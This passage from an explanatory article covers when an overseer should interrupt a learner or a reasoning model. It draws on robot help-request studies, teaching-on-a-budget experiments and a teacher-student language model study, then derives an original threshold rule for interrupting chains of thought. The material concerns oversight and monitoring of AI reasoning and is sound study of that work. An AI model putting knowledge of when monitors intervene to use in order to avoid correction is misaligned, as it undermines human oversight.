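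The user limits how often the robot hands over control, for example to 1% of steps, and the software sets thresholds that only the most unfamiliar or riskiest 1% of past situations exceed. The robot takes back control only once the estimated risk is below the median of past estimates. This stricter condition keeps control from switching back and forth.

In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. After training with this method, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 after training in which a person watched continuously and chose when to step in, and in 49 after training with only one of the method's two tests. However, the person controlled the robot for about 44 steps per successful training attempt with this method, compared with 20 when the person chose when to step in. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from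 extra demonstrations.

A user study gives better evidence that the method saves attention. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. When the robots asked for help, they completed 9.2 tasks on average with 7.9 interventions. When people had to decide for themselves when to intervene, the robots completed 5.1 tasks with 10.6 interventions. People also had time to play a card-matching game when the robots asked for help, but not when they had to monitor all three.

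### Where to spend limited help

Some steps matter much more than others. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained game-playing agent advise another agent that was still learning. The teacher could suggest an action only a limited number of times. In the game Pac-Man, it could do so 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. They compared four strategies:

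- **Early advising:** give all the advice at the start.
- **Importance advising:** give advice only when the choice of action matters a lot.
- **Mistake correcting:** have the student announce its next action, and give advice only if the choice matters and the action is wrong.
- **Predictive advising:** do the same, but predict the student's action instead of having it announced.

They defined the importance of a situation s as:

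I(s) = value of the best action − value of the worst action.

If the best move should lead to 300 more points and the worst to 290, the importance is 10, and advice would be largely wasted. If the worst move would instead let a ghost catch Pac-Man and lead to only 50 more points, the importance is 250.

Mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising in Pac-Man, and importance advising was usually at least slightly better than early advising. Predictive advising sometimes matched mistake correcting, but it did slightly worse than importance advising in a pairing where the teacher predicted only 61% of the student's actions correctly. The researchers tested the students without advice, so these differences reflect learning. They also tried ten importance thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, which favours the three strategies that use a threshold.

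Torrey and Taylor treated mistake correcting as an upper bound because students don't normally announce their actions. A reasoning model often writes down its next step before taking it. An overseer of a chain of thought can therefore come closer to mistake correcting, provided it can recognise a mistake.

Torrey and Taylor limited how much advice the teacher could give but didn't count the attention it needed to watch every step. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* counts that attention too, and tries to reduce it by having the student and teacher jointly initiate advice.

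An overseer may also have to choose which whole problems to help with. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, had a larger language model explain problems to a smaller one. For each problem, the teacher estimated:

benefit = student's confidence in the right answer with an explanation − its confidence without one.

After seeing a few examples of the student's answers with and without help, the teacher estimated how much an explanation would help on each question and explained those with the largest expected benefit. On a set of questions that require several facts, the student scored 58% alone and 71% when the teacher explained the 40% of questions where it expected to help most. Accuracy was 69% with explanations for 80% of the questions and 63% with explanations for all of them. This last drop occurred because some explanations replaced sound reasoning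 with worse reasoning.

The peak of 71% depended on an answer key, which the teacher used to estimate the benefit of helping. Without the key, the gain was smaller, but helping with 20% of questions still brought accuracy within a point of helping with all of them. The models were small by current standards, and the teacher gave its explanation before the student began reasoning. But the experiment shows that a teacher whose help is useful on average can lower accuracy by helping too often.

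### A rule for interrupting

The following rule is an original derivation, not a published result. It uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the chain will end badly if the overseer leaves it alone.
- r is the chance that an interruption repairs a chain that would have ended badly.
- b is the chance that it spoils a chain that would have ended well.
- L is the loss from a bad ending.
- V is the value of a good ending.
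- c is every other cost of interrupting, such as delay, extra tokens and human attention.

The expected benefit of an interruption is p × r × L. The expected damage is (1 − p) × b × V, plus c. The overseer should interrupt when the benefit is larger, which means when:

p > (bV + c) / (rL + bV).

The resources used to read the chain are not part of c, because the overseer has already used them by the time it decides whether to interrupt. In training, c should include the practice the model loses by being interrupted. If c is greater than rL, the overseer should never interrupt, however likely a bad ending is.

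Int-Bench provides rough values for r and b. The student that Teo and colleagues tested solved 43% of the problems alone and failed 57%. Of the teachers' interventions, 25.5% repaired an answer and 5.4% spoiled one. Dividing these shares by the failure and success rates, respectively, gives r = 0.255 / 0.57, or about 0.45, and b = 0.054 / 0.43, or about 0.13. The values are rough because the chains that teachers interrupted were not perfectly representative. Adjusting for this would raise the 22% threshold to about 26%.

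Suppose 50 of 1,000 chains will end badly. An overseer flags 40 of these and 95 of the 950 good chains, so a flagged chain has about a 30% chance of ending badly. If the overseer interrupts all 135 flagged chains, it repairs 18 of the bad ones and spoils about 12 of the good ones.

| Stakes and other costs | Interrupt when p is above | Net gain from interrupting all 135 flagged chains |
|---|---|---|
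| V = 1, L = 1, c = 0 | 22% | +6 |
| V = 1, L = 1, c = 0.1 | 40% | −8 |
| V = 1, L = 10, c = 0.1 | 5% | +154 |

The net gain is measured in units of one good ending. In the first row, the overseer reads all 1,000 chains to gain six extra right answers, which may not be worthwhile. In the last row, oversight is very valuable, even though the flags and error rates are the same.

The rule also helps explain why constant intervention can work well in Int-Bench. Even in mathematics, its best subject, the student failed about 30% of the problems, which is above the 22% threshold for c = 0. A teacher that had only the failure rate for each subject would therefore do best to interrupt every time. With c at 0.1, the threshold is 40%, and the teacher should usually not interrupt in mathematics. This assumes that r and b are the same in each subject, which they probably aren't.

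A milder interruption has its own threshold. Suppose a hypothetical reminder repairs 20% of bad chains and spoils 1% of good ones, while a correction has the Int-Bench values. If V and L are 1 and c is 0.01 for both, the overseer should do nothing when p is below about 10%, send a reminder between 10% and 32%, and send a correction above that.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares interrupting now with never interrupting, but an overseer can also wait and decide later. Suppose p is 50%, V and L are 1, and c is 0.1. Interrupting now has an expected gain of 0.06. If the next few sentences will show whether the model is correcting itself, p might be equally likely to become 10% or 90%. The overseer would then interrupt only at 90%, for a gain of 0.29. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of about 0.15, more than twice that of interrupting now.

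Waiting can also make an error harder to repair. In this example, waiting is still the better choice unless the delay lowers r from 0.45 to below about 0.26. But if the next step is an irreversible action, r may fall to zero, so the overseer should not wait.

The values of r and b are also too favourable for most real overseers, because the teachers in Int-Bench had the solutions. If an overseer without the solutions repaired 30% of bad chains and spoiled 20% of good ones, the threshold with V and L at 1 and c at zero would be 40% instead of 22%.

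Finally, p is an estimate, and small errors matter most when the threshold is low. Suppose the overseer should interrupt at 5%, and estimates p by letting the model finish the chain 16 times. If the true chance of a bad ending is 10%, all 16 attempts will end well about 19% of the time, in which case the overseer won't interrupt. Estimates that are too high cause false alarms, which add up over 40 checks. The overseer should therefore combine evidence from several checks, as SOMA does, unless the next action could do serious harm.
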